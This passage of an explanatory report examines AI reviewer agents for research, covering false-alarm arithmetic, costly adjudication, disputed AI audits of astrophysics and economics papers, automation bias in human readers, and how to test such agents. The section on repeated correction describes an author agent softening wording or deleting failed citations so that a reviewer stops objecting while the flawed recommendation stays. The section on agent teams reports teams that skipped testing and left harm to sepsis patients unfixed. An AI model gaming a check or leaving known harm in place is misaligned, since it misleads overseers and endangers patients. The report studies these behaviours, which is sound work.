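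The agents made more incorrect criticisms than the top human reviewers did, which seems to contradict King and Worthington's finding. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the three models in the *Nature* study, and Kim and colleagues compared the agents with the best human reviewer on each paper instead of with all the reviewers. The *Nature* papers also often came with code and many supplementary files, and losing track of material across long documents was one of the three main causes of the agents' incorrect criticisms, along with a poor grasp of how a particular subfield works and exaggerating minor issues.

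James Zou, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI assistance for human reviewers, describes a similar pattern in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*. He says AI is strongest on objective, checkable inconsistencies and weaker at judging how new or important the research is.

In the *Nature* study, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers and found a 21% overlap between two agents but only 3% between two people. Two agents are therefore more likely to repeat each other than two people are. But 26% of the issues that the agents raised were ones that no human reviewer had mentioned, so a journal that already has two or three people reviewing a paper could still learn something from adding one agent.

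## False alarms and the work of sorting them

Suppose the hospital's research assistant now writes cleaner reports, and only 8 of the 400 claims in its latest one are wrong. The reviewer agent catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, so it will flag about 7 of the 8 wrong claims and about 12 of the 392 correct ones. Although both rates sound good, only 38% of its findings are real errors.

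The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the base rate (here 0.02), $r$ is the recall (0.90) and $f$ is the share of correct claims that the agent flags (0.03). The table applies it to the same agent and other reports of 400 claims.

| Errors in the report | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 11 | 77% |
| 8 | 7 | 12 | 38% |
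| 2 | 2 | 12 | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 7% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows because most claims are correct in all of them. False alarms outnumber real findings when fewer than about 13 of the 400 claims are wrong. With 8 errors, catching all of them would raise the agent's precision only from 38% to 40%, while flagging 1% of correct claims instead of 3% would raise it to 65%.

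An agent may therefore look much better on AI-written drafts than on published papers. Tyler Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026) quotes a report by *The Economist* on both kinds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of their 1,000 AI-written papers. Refine, a company that checks research, reviewed 100 randomly chosen papers from the top five economics journals and found a grave error in one in ten. *The Economist* warns that the two results are not directly comparable, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in base rates.

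When real errors become rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as happened in physics tests for language models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that when experts re-examined answers the tests had marked wrong, most of the fault lay with the graders, the reference solutions or the questions. Only 12 of 250 such answers contained a physics error, according to *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026). About 5% of the "wrong" marks were therefore correct, if only physics errors count.

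### The time it takes to settle a finding

A reviewer agent with low precision can still be useful. At Illingworth's two minutes per claim, a person would need more than 13 hours to check all 400 claims. If each of the agent's 19 findings takes five minutes to settle, the hospital spends about an hour and a half on them and saves almost 12 hours, though it perhaps misses one error. If the findings take more than about 42 minutes each, settling them takes longer than checking every claim by hand.

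*Adjudication*, deciding whether a finding is a real error, can therefore matter more than precision, and cheaper models don't reduce its cost. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that reruns the data and code published with economics articles and looks for differences from the printed results. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Merging LLMs and economics research* (Cowen, 2026), it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles or their appendices. Some of these may be trivial, such as a last decimal that changed with a newer version of the software. Even at 15 minutes per article, sorting them would take one person about five months of full-time work.

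Restricting the agent to errors with a definite answer helps reduce false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5-based checker that looks only for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers and ignores novelty, significance, clarity and typos. Human experts examined 316 of its findings and confirmed 83.2%. The checker then reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers, or nearly 12,000 in total. If its precision stayed the same, about 2,000 of those were false alarms, and someone would have to read the findings to identify them.

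### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In August, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported that AI agents were finding errors in the scientific literature, some of them decades old. In November, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that he had found many more by using Claude Opus 5.5 to audit astrophysics papers. By his account, he indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors. He said that other papers had cited these errors many times and that most remained uncorrected.

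Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers and supports using AI to correct the literature, examined the audit's figures in *In defense of astrophysics*. He points out that the audit gave most of the papers only a shallow screening. It searched 50,269 of them for signs such as chatbot phrases, shared text, retractions and leftover "TODO" notes, and found very little wrong. It checked 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and another 459 added later, and all 872 "major errors" on the list came from these papers.

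That is 1.3 major errors per paper, but we can't tell from the count alone how many are real. If we guess that each paper makes 100 claims an agent could object to, an agent that wrongly flagged 1.3% of them would produce an equally long list from 659 flawless papers.

Someone has to read the findings. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, read a few about papers he knew. The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy relates to its mass. According to the audit, the simulation agrees with observations over cosmic time only if one mixes different calibrations, or methods of estimating the amount of heavy elements from a galaxy's light.

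Torrey thought the claim that the simulations matched the observations was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. He found the audit's proposed correction barely readable. It also relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the original claim, since he had co-written one of the papers that criticised it.

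Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own, and that experts have ended up spending their time correcting the AI. His evidence for "many" is weak, because Torrey chose papers he was familiar with and a few findings can't establish the precision of a list of 872. The list could still contain hundreds of real errors.

Some items should be easier to settle than the first. The fourth, for example, concerns a method for simulating how an exploding star pushes the gas around it. According to the audit, one adjustment breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims. An expert can check this by comparing the total momentum before and after the adjustment.

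Handmer could have measured the precision before announcing the total. Experts could have estimated it to within about 14 percentage points by checking a random sample of 50 findings. At half an hour per finding, that would have taken 25 hours, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer but not much for a project alleging major errors in hundreds of papers.

### Five flags in mathematics, all real

Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes a much better experience in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he checked each one himself and found that all five were real.

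One of the papers was his own. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed a property of certain functions, but that the theorem still seemed to hold once this was corrected. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were more serious and included counterexamples to theorems as stated.

Castillo-Ramirez had an easier job than Torrey. If an AI flags a lemma as false for $n = 2$ and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, and the answer does not depend on taste. Torrey had to judge whether a simulation matched observations closely enough, which required knowing which calibrations astronomers trust. Castillo-Ramirez also picked papers he could judge and had only five flags to check, while the astrophysics audit produced more than one per paper.

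The number of flags may explain some of the difference. A model that flags an error only when it has a concrete counterexample will raise few false alarms, but it may miss many real errors. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. Five out of five is also a small sample. A checker with only 55% precision would produce five correct flags in a row about one time in 20.

Many results in economic theory are theorems, but the search for errors seems to go less well there than in mathematics. Cowen quotes *The Economist* on an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgment that finds the flaw. An economist who suspects one step of a proof may therefore get more from asking an agent about that step than from asking it to list everything wrong with the paper.

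### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are economists at the University of California, Berkeley, who study inequality and taxes on the rich. In October 2026, an anonymous writer published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website with the results of an AI audit of 138 papers. The website lists 2,035 problems and classifies 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number. It reports at least one such problem in 69% of the papers.

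The procedure was more careful than a single pass by one model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately. They obtained the replication data, recomputed the headline numbers, checked whether cited sources supported the claims and questioned the assumptions. A third agent then tried to refute every problem they reported, discarded the ones it refuted and looked for any that both auditors had missed. It graded each remaining problem as major, moderate or minor, and separately graded its confidence.

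Cowen (2026) brought the audit to a wide audience in a post with the same title. He called the audit thorough and wrote that the two economists' work, and the policy arguments based on it, needed a radical re-evaluation. Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job. Zucman replied that other researchers had scrutinised the work for many years, and that its code and data were public.

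The audit's website gives a verdict and a list of problems for each paper, but the writer did not release the code, data or calculations behind them. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replications in general, argues that they must be replicable too. Kelkar quotes him as saying that the missing material "is enough to ignore the exercise". No independent check of the findings seems to have appeared since. Kelkar, who also works at Berkeley, thinks the dispute has achieved nothing, and expects AI review to help science mainly where the reviewer and the author cooperate.

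Zucman's reply does not refute any particular finding, because an error can survive years of scrutiny. But the audit's totals are weak evidence too. Refine found a grave error in one in ten papers after a person reviewed the serious findings, while the anonymous audit, which used an agent to judge the findings, found a major error in more than two in three. The two projects covered different papers and may have defined serious errors differently, so the human check may explain some of the gap but not all of it.

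Of the 722 major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 703 (97%) made the paper's claim too strong. This is the most damaging figure, because honest slips should fall more evenly on both sides. However, the adjudicator graded problems by how far they undermined the headline claim. An error that made the claim too weak would not undermine it, so the adjudicator might have graded it below moderate, which would leave it out of the count. Auditors told to probe every assumption may also find more reasons to doubt a result than to strengthen it. Running the same audit on work by economists who reached opposite conclusions would show how much of the 97% comes from the method.

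### What makes a finding cheap to settle

A reader could settle some findings in the audit of Saez and Zucman in an afternoon, while economists could dispute others for years. One that could be settled quickly concerns a 2026 paper by Tippet and Zucman on a minimum tax for very rich British households. The tax would bring each household's payments up to 2% of its wealth. Tippet and Zucman assume that everyone worth over £100 million already pays 0.2% of their wealth in income tax. According to the audit, the study they cite uses 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion, and with that figure the tax would raise about £8 billion instead of £10 billion.

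The finding gives the source, the figure and the effect on the result, so a reader can check whether the cited study uses 1.2% and then redo the calculation. If the study doesn't use 1.2%, the finding is wrong, and the reader has spent only a few minutes checking it.

In another finding, the auditors object that Saez and Zucman treat shareholders as paying all of the corporate tax, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay part of it. They estimate that this choice accounts for a fifth to a third of the measured fall in the top 1%'s tax rate. The estimate is useful, but a reviewer can't settle which assumption is right by checking the files. In a third kind of finding, the auditors could not rebuild a paper's numbers from the public data. This might mean the numbers are wrong, a file is missing or the agents made a mistake. A reviewer agent should label such a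 finding "unverified", as FactReview does, and not count it as an error.

The form of a finding also affects how long it takes to settle. If a reviewer agent tells the hospital that "the analysis may not adequately handle missing data", the statistician has to look for the problem before judging it. The statistician can check the finding much faster if it identifies the line of the script that turns missing discharge dates into stays of zero days, and reports that the median stay rises from 4.7 to 5.1 days without those rows. Similarly, a finding about a citation is easier to check if it quotes the exact passage from the source, as is an objection to a general rule if it gives a single case that breaks the rule.

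A severity rating helps the reader decide which findings to check first, though it doesn't make them quicker to verify. The most useful ratings state a consequence the reader can check, such as "changes the recommendation on beds". Kim and colleagues found that agents tend to exaggerate minor issues, so the label "major" alone is not very useful. Severity and confidence also need separate ratings, as in the Saez and Zucman audit, because a possible error in the main result can deserve attention before a definite error in a footnote.

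Another agent can do some of the sorting. Suppose an adjudicator agent goes through the 19 findings from the opening example and rejects three-quarters of the false alarms, but also one in ten of the real errors. About 9 findings remain, and more than two-thirds of them are real. The benefit shrinks if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes. A person still has to check a sample of the results, including some of the rejected findings.

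Audits of published work also raise the question of who will check the findings. An agent can produce hundreds of accusations with little effort, while the experts who have to answer them are scarce. If each of the 147 major findings about Saez and Zucman took two hours to check, the work would take nearly 300 hours. At that rate, checking all 2,035 problems would take about two working years. Publishing the code behind each finding would cut that time, as would a shared record of results. Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public log for each paper that lists reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. The log could also list rejected findings, so that the next person to run an agent on the paper does not have to refute the same false alarms.

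Headline numbers make it easy for readers to skip this sorting. Discussing the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that confidence in such findings depends less on the headline number than on matters such as how the AI system was designed and validated. Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expected a comprehensive audit to uncover some fraud and many more ordinary errors. A single total that combines fraud, ordinary errors and false alarms could make a field look far worse than it is.

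### Alarm fatigue and the choice of threshold

People who hear many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones. Bedside monitors cause this *alarm fatigue* among hospital staff, and a reviewer agent can cause it too. A statistician who has dismissed ten of the agent's findings in a row will probably give the eleventh less attention.

A setting that catches more errors can leave more of them in the report if the reviewer doesn't examine every finding properly. In the opening example, the agent reports about 7 real errors and 12 false alarms. A stricter setting that lowers its recall to 75% and flags only 0.5% of correct claims would report 6 real errors and 2 false alarms. If the statistician examines every finding, the original setting leads to about one more error being found. But if the statistician tires and properly examines only two-thirds of the 19 findings, they will find about 5 errors,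 fewer than the 6 they would find by examining all 8 findings on the shorter list. The longer list is better only if the statistician examines more than about 83% of it.

One threshold for all findings is rarely the best choice, because some take much longer to settle than others. Rearranging the formula that OpenAI used for its code reviewer shows when a finding is worth reporting:

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

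As before, $p$ is the chance that the finding is correct and $V$ is the time needed to verify it. $S$, the time that a correct finding saves, is again 30 minutes, and $F$, the damage from a false alarm, is 5 minutes. A mismatch between the text and a table takes perhaps one minute to verify, so the agent should report it if $p$ exceeds 17%. A doubt about the choice of control group might take 20 minutes to verify, so the agent should report it only if $p$ exceeds 71%. But if a wrong control group would waste a week of the hospital's work, even a small suspicion is worth 20 minutes of checking.

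These thresholds depend on the agent's probabilities being accurate, and CRED found that models' confidence scores were poorly calibrated. A team can estimate the probabilities from its own records instead. If people confirmed 8 of the last 40 warnings about units, the next one has roughly a 20% chance of being right. The team should keep separate records for AI-written drafts and for manuscripts that experts have already corrected, because errors are rarer in the latter.

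## How a clean report can create false confidence

A clean report from the reviewer agent may lead the hospital's statistician to trust even the parts of the document that the agent never examined, such as the choice of wards, and to read the whole document less carefully. The final version can then contain more errors than if the statistician had worked alone.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the effects of automation bias into commission errors, where people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A clean report makes omission errors more likely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes over-reliance on machines to how people allocate limited attention. On that view, it is reasonable for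 a reviewer to spend less time on a table that the agent has checked, but harmful if they also spend less time on the parts it has not checked.

### The arithmetic of a less careful reader

Suppose a draft has 100 errors, and an attentive reader working alone would catch 60 of them. A reviewer agent is able to check for only 50, such as mismatched numbers and misquoted sources, and it catches 45 of those. It cannot detect the other 50, such as discarded runs or data that were already wrong when received.

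| Who checks the draft | Reader's catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 60% | 40 |
| Agent alone | – | 55 |
| Agent, then an attentive reader | 60% | 22 |
| Agent, then a relaxed reader | 20% | 44 |

With the relaxed reader, the hospital is worse off than if it had no agent. To find the break-even point, let $h$ be the share of errors the reader catches alone, $a$ the share the agent catches, and $c$ the share of the remaining errors that the reader catches after the agent. The two arrangements leave equally many errors when

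$$(1-a)(1-c) = 1-h, \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{h-a}{1-a} = \frac{0.60-0.45}{1-0.45} \approx 27\%$$

If the agent alone catches more errors than the reader alone, the formula gives a negative number, and adding the agent can't increase the number of missed errors, however inattentive the reader becomes. This may be common, because 60% is about twice the share of major errors that the *BMJ* reviewers caught. A reader who catches 30% alone misses 70 of 100 errors, so the agent helps even if that reader stops reading.

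However, the total does not show that the mix of surviving errors changes. Working alone, this weaker reader catches 30% of the 50 errors that the agent cannot detect, so 35 survive. If the reader's catch rate drops to 20% when the agent is added, 40 survive. The agent cannot make up for reduced attention to these errors, which are often the ones that would change the decision about beds.

A reader can also use the agent's work to catch more errors. Suppose the attentive reader spends no time on the five detectable errors that the agent missed and all of it on the other 50, which raises the catch rate on those 50 from 60% to 80%. Then 15 errors remain instead of 22.

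### People who check after a machine

No experiment appears to have tested how scientists read research that an AI reviewer has cleared. Studies of AI review at conferences have mostly measured other things. For example, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference and reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria. It does not settle how best to combine AI and human reviews.

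The closest match to a clean report comes from a factory task. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

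Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of every board and took their time. The students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. So a log showing that the statistician scrolled through every page would be weak evidence of careful reading.

The robot was still useful. It had marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who kept its marks would miss fewer than two. Someone working alone who found 84% of all the defects, the rate for the five the robot missed, would miss about 15. In the worked example, a similar fall in attention would lower the share of errors the reader catches from 60% to 47% and leave 29 errors, which is still fewer than 40.

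How much less effort people put into a second check may depend on how good the first checker is. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found that people did not slacken when they checked after a moderately reliable partner, and people may even try harder after a poor one. If this holds for reviewer agents, readers will reduce their own checking most when the agent is most reliable.

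A programming experiment gives a rough estimate of $c$. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted faults. The AI reviews, written by GPT-4, identified 42% of the faults on average. Developers reported a median of 50%, whether or not they started from these reviews. Comparing a mean with a median is imprecise, but the figures suggest that developers who started from the AI reviews found only about 14% of the faults the AI had missed. That is the break-even rate for these numbers, so the AI review made no difference to the total.

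Inattention may not explain all of this, since the faults that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. But the developers did focus on the lines that the AI review flagged. They also saved no time, averaging 56 minutes per review with the AI's help and 42 without it, although the difference was not significant. But when the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted fault, the developers usually reported them all.

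*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment with scientists, which tested AI as an assistant, not as a reviewer that clears work. The experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for coding errors. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, and teams that could use ChatGPT found 0.74. The two groups reproduced results at similar rates (94% and 91%) and did not differ significantly on minor errors.

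Over-reliance on ChatGPT may explain this result, but the teams that used it most found more errors than those that used it least, the opposite of what we would expect from over-reliance. That difference was not significant. The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably find more of the errors themselves.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

False advice from an AI system can worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic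 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points include both automation bias, which is the harm done by wrong advice, and the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led the physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

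Doctors were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which sources looked convincing. Still, passing a support check may give a false claim the same kind of backing that seemed to change these doctors' minds.

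Much larger effects are possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The worked example's drop from 60% to 20% is therefore severe but not absurd. However, the study gave radiologists an explicit wrong answer, which may sway people more than a report that flags nothing.

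*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, found no such influence. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison would not reveal a problem they overlooked because the chatbot had not mentioned it.

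### Agents also check less in teams

Adding another agent to check the work may not solve the problem, because agents can leave checking to each other too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The data made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

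Each team had a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's programs caught. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for two weaker models.

A language model then read the transcripts to find out why. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the harm once they discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, where the gaps were also smaller.

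Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everyone. The coder had to keep revising until the reviewer approved. None of these arrangements consistently closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable fix was to give one agent responsibility for the finished program's safety and authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification first.

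The study used only Claude models and did not test whether an author agent becomes careless when told that a reviewer agent will check its work. But it suggests a weakness in dividing review into narrow checks. One agent can approve the hospital's numbers and another its citations without either checking whether the evidence justifies closing beds.

### How repeated correction can hide a problem

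Many systems send the reviewer's findings back to the author agent and then review the revised work. anywhere-agents' *implement review* documents a loop for coding agents in which Codex reviews the changes and Claude applies fixes until the review comes back clean. Such a loop corrects many real mistakes, but it ends when the reviewer stops objecting, and an author agent can get the reviewer to stop without solving the problem.

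Suppose the hospital's first draft says "The new procedure shortens stays" and recommends closing 12 beds. The reviewer agent objects that the report has no comparison with other wards. The author agent changes the sentence to "The new procedure appears to shorten stays", and the reviewer agent objects again. The third version is "Stays were shorter after the new procedure began". This is true, so the reviewer agent stops objecting, but the report still recommends closing 12 beds. That recommendation depends on a causal claim the report no longer makes, and a reader is less likely to notice the gap than in the first draft.

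Other edits have the same effect. The author agent can delete a citation that fails its support check and keep the claim, or replace a disputed "4.2 days" with "about four days". No published study seems to have measured how often agents do this.

Repetition also gives an uncorrected error more chances to pass. If the author agent wrongly disputes a finding and leaves the error in place, and each new review has an independent 25% chance of missing the error, the chance that at least one of five reviews misses it is

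$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

A loop that stops at the first clean review will then pass the error about three times in four. The true figure is probably lower, because the reviews are not independent and a model that caught the error once is likely to catch it again. A system can avoid passing the error this way by keeping each finding open until someone records the evidence that settles it.

The corrections also hide evidence that the author agent may be unreliable. If 30 of the report's 50 citations were wrong at first, the statistician has good reason to distrust the author agent's choice of method too, but after the loop all 50 citations look fine. A history of the findings, with the original and final wording side by side, would preserve that evidence and show which sentences were softened.

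### Remedies and the evidence for them

A reviewer agent can list what it did and did not check. Instead of reporting "no findings", the hospital's agent could say that it matched 41 numbers to the output file and compared 38 of 50 citations with their sources, using only the abstract for 21 of them. It could add that it did not check the discharge dates or look for comparison wards. Such a list takes little effort to produce and makes clear what the agent checked, but there seems to be no direct test of whether readers then check the rest.

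The nearest evidence is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show how much each cue contributed. A traffic light shows readers where an error is likely, which a list of unchecked items does not, and it would stay green if all the models missed the same error.

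A report that shows evidence instead of a verdict may create less false confidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers about documents using either retrieved passages or an AI explanation. Both saved time compared with using the PDF alone, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and detect fewer wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple questions. For complex questions, sending people to the whole document may work better.

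*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect of explanations. In the study, 208 members of the public decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change these rates. But only 55% to 57% of participants who saw an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation.

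In their experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same page, one click away. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. A reviewer agent should therefore print the relevant passage or table row next to the claim. But every group in Warren's experiment had the evidence, so the results cannot show how much the evidence itself helped.

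Better wording alone is unlikely to prevent false confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that rephrasing an AI's justification or adding calibrated confidence statements did not help people detect wrong answers, while adding relevant outside information did. Layout can matter when people check a chain of reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people correctly judged the reasoning 85.6% of the time with an interactive graph and 73.5% with ordinary text. In *PaperTrail* (2026), users valued the idea of cards that paired each claim with its evidence, but the cards' fixed layout restricted how they could check the claims.

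Evidence can also mislead readers, as it misled the doctors in the dermatology study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that selected or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive. The reader needs enough of the surrounding text to notice, for example, that a passage is about mice.

Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI review only after a person has inspected the code, so that the review cannot influence where the person looks. This should protect against omission errors, since the reader does not yet know what the agent found. It protects less well against bad advice given later. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images before seeing an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, the AI led them to reverse a correct judgment 38 times and to correct a wrong one 29 times.

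Whether the AI or the human reviews first may also matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Reading first also loses most of the time the agent was meant to save. The statistician could instead read only the question, the method and the conclusion, and write down any doubts before opening the findings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that build and test software, proposes recording the human's judgment before revealing the machine's. The disagreements then show whether the person is still reviewing, since someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors probably isn't.

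**Adding known errors to the reader's queue** measures the reader's catch rate, which the calculation depends on. A colleague plants the errors after the agent's review, so that the agent cannot remove them, and takes them out before anyone uses the report. The errors should be of kinds the agent cannot detect, such as an analysis that leaves out patients who are still in hospital.

If the statistician catches 4 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is probably between 6% and 44%. That shows that the rate has fallen well below 60%, but not whether it is below the break-even rate of 27%. Even catching 20 of 100 would leave a range of about 13% to 29%, which still includes 27%, so a small team would have to collect results for months.

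The size of the planted errors also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones. They often recognised a wrong rating but did not change their own, so the test should also record whether the reader acts on an error.

There is little evidence that planted errors also keep readers alert, although that is one reason people propose them. They can at least reveal a slower decline in checking skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that better automated checking makes skill at checking research less valuable, so people may put less effort into developing it. The attentive reader's 60% could then fall too, and the hospital would notice only if the statistician sometimes checked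 a report without the agent.

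## How to test a reviewer agent before relying on it

A reviewer agent that finds 99% of the planted errors in economics papers may miss half the errors in a hospital's reports. To measure this, the hospital can run the agent on a set of the hospital's own drafts, some of which contain errors the testers already know about. The runs are cheap, and most of the work is choosing the errors and deciding which of the agent's findings are right.

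### Choosing the errors and the drafts

The hospital first lists the kinds of error that would do damage, starting with those it has had to correct before. Suppose it chooses three classes: a number that contradicts its output file, a citation that does not support its sentence, and a method that does not suit the question. Within each class, an error is serious if it could change a decision and otherwise minor. The list will change over time, so it needs version numbers, like the CRED list of Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, to keep people from comparing scores based on different versions.

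Before anybody sees a result, the hospital should also write down the score the agent must reach. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a test of a verifier of scientific computations that followed this order. The researchers piloted the planted errors on 100 tasks, then finalized their procedure and the verifier's thresholds. They then audited the verifier on 1,200 cases not used to tune it.

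The drafts should come from the author agent that the hospital uses and include their files and execution records. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of the verifiers used to train language models, found that a verifier's errors change as the model it checks improves, and recommends measuring the verifier on that model's own outputs. A journal would instead use typical submissions, with the authors' permission, often without execution records.

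The test uses several copies of each draft, one untouched and the others with planted errors. Experts judge whether each problem the agent reports in the untouched copy is a real error or a false alarm. They don't have to establish that the copy is free of errors, which would take an expert days. Precision, the share of reported problems that are real errors, should be calculated from the untouched copies alone, because planted errors would raise the base rate of errors and inflate the result.

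Planted errors should not be easier to find than natural ones, so a planted wrong median has to appear everywhere the report gives that figure. To plant an unsuitable method, the tester can rerun the analysis without the patients who are still in hospital, so that the text, code and output are all consistent with the wrong figure.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity. For citations, a subtle error slightly changed a quoted value, a clear one credited the source with the wrong method, and a blatant one reversed the source's conclusion. On astrophysics papers, the ten stronger reviewer systems caught an average of 9% of the subtle citation errors, 13% of the clear ones and 24% of the blatant ones. But more severe errors were not always easier to catch. Among general errors in machine-learning papers, the systems caught 71% of the subtle ones and only 45% of the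 clear ones, because the subtle ones were typos and repeated words.

Including natural errors keeps the test from being limited to errors the tester thought to plant. The hospital can take them from reports it later corrected or from its own reviewers' comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used reviewers' comments, drawing on 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents. Three AI reviewers caught at most 5% to 7% of the concerns that a fact could settle. The best of them caught 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all. The files' authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three reviewers missed and 55% of those that the AI caught, so the missed concerns were not trivial.

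### Running the agent and judging its findings

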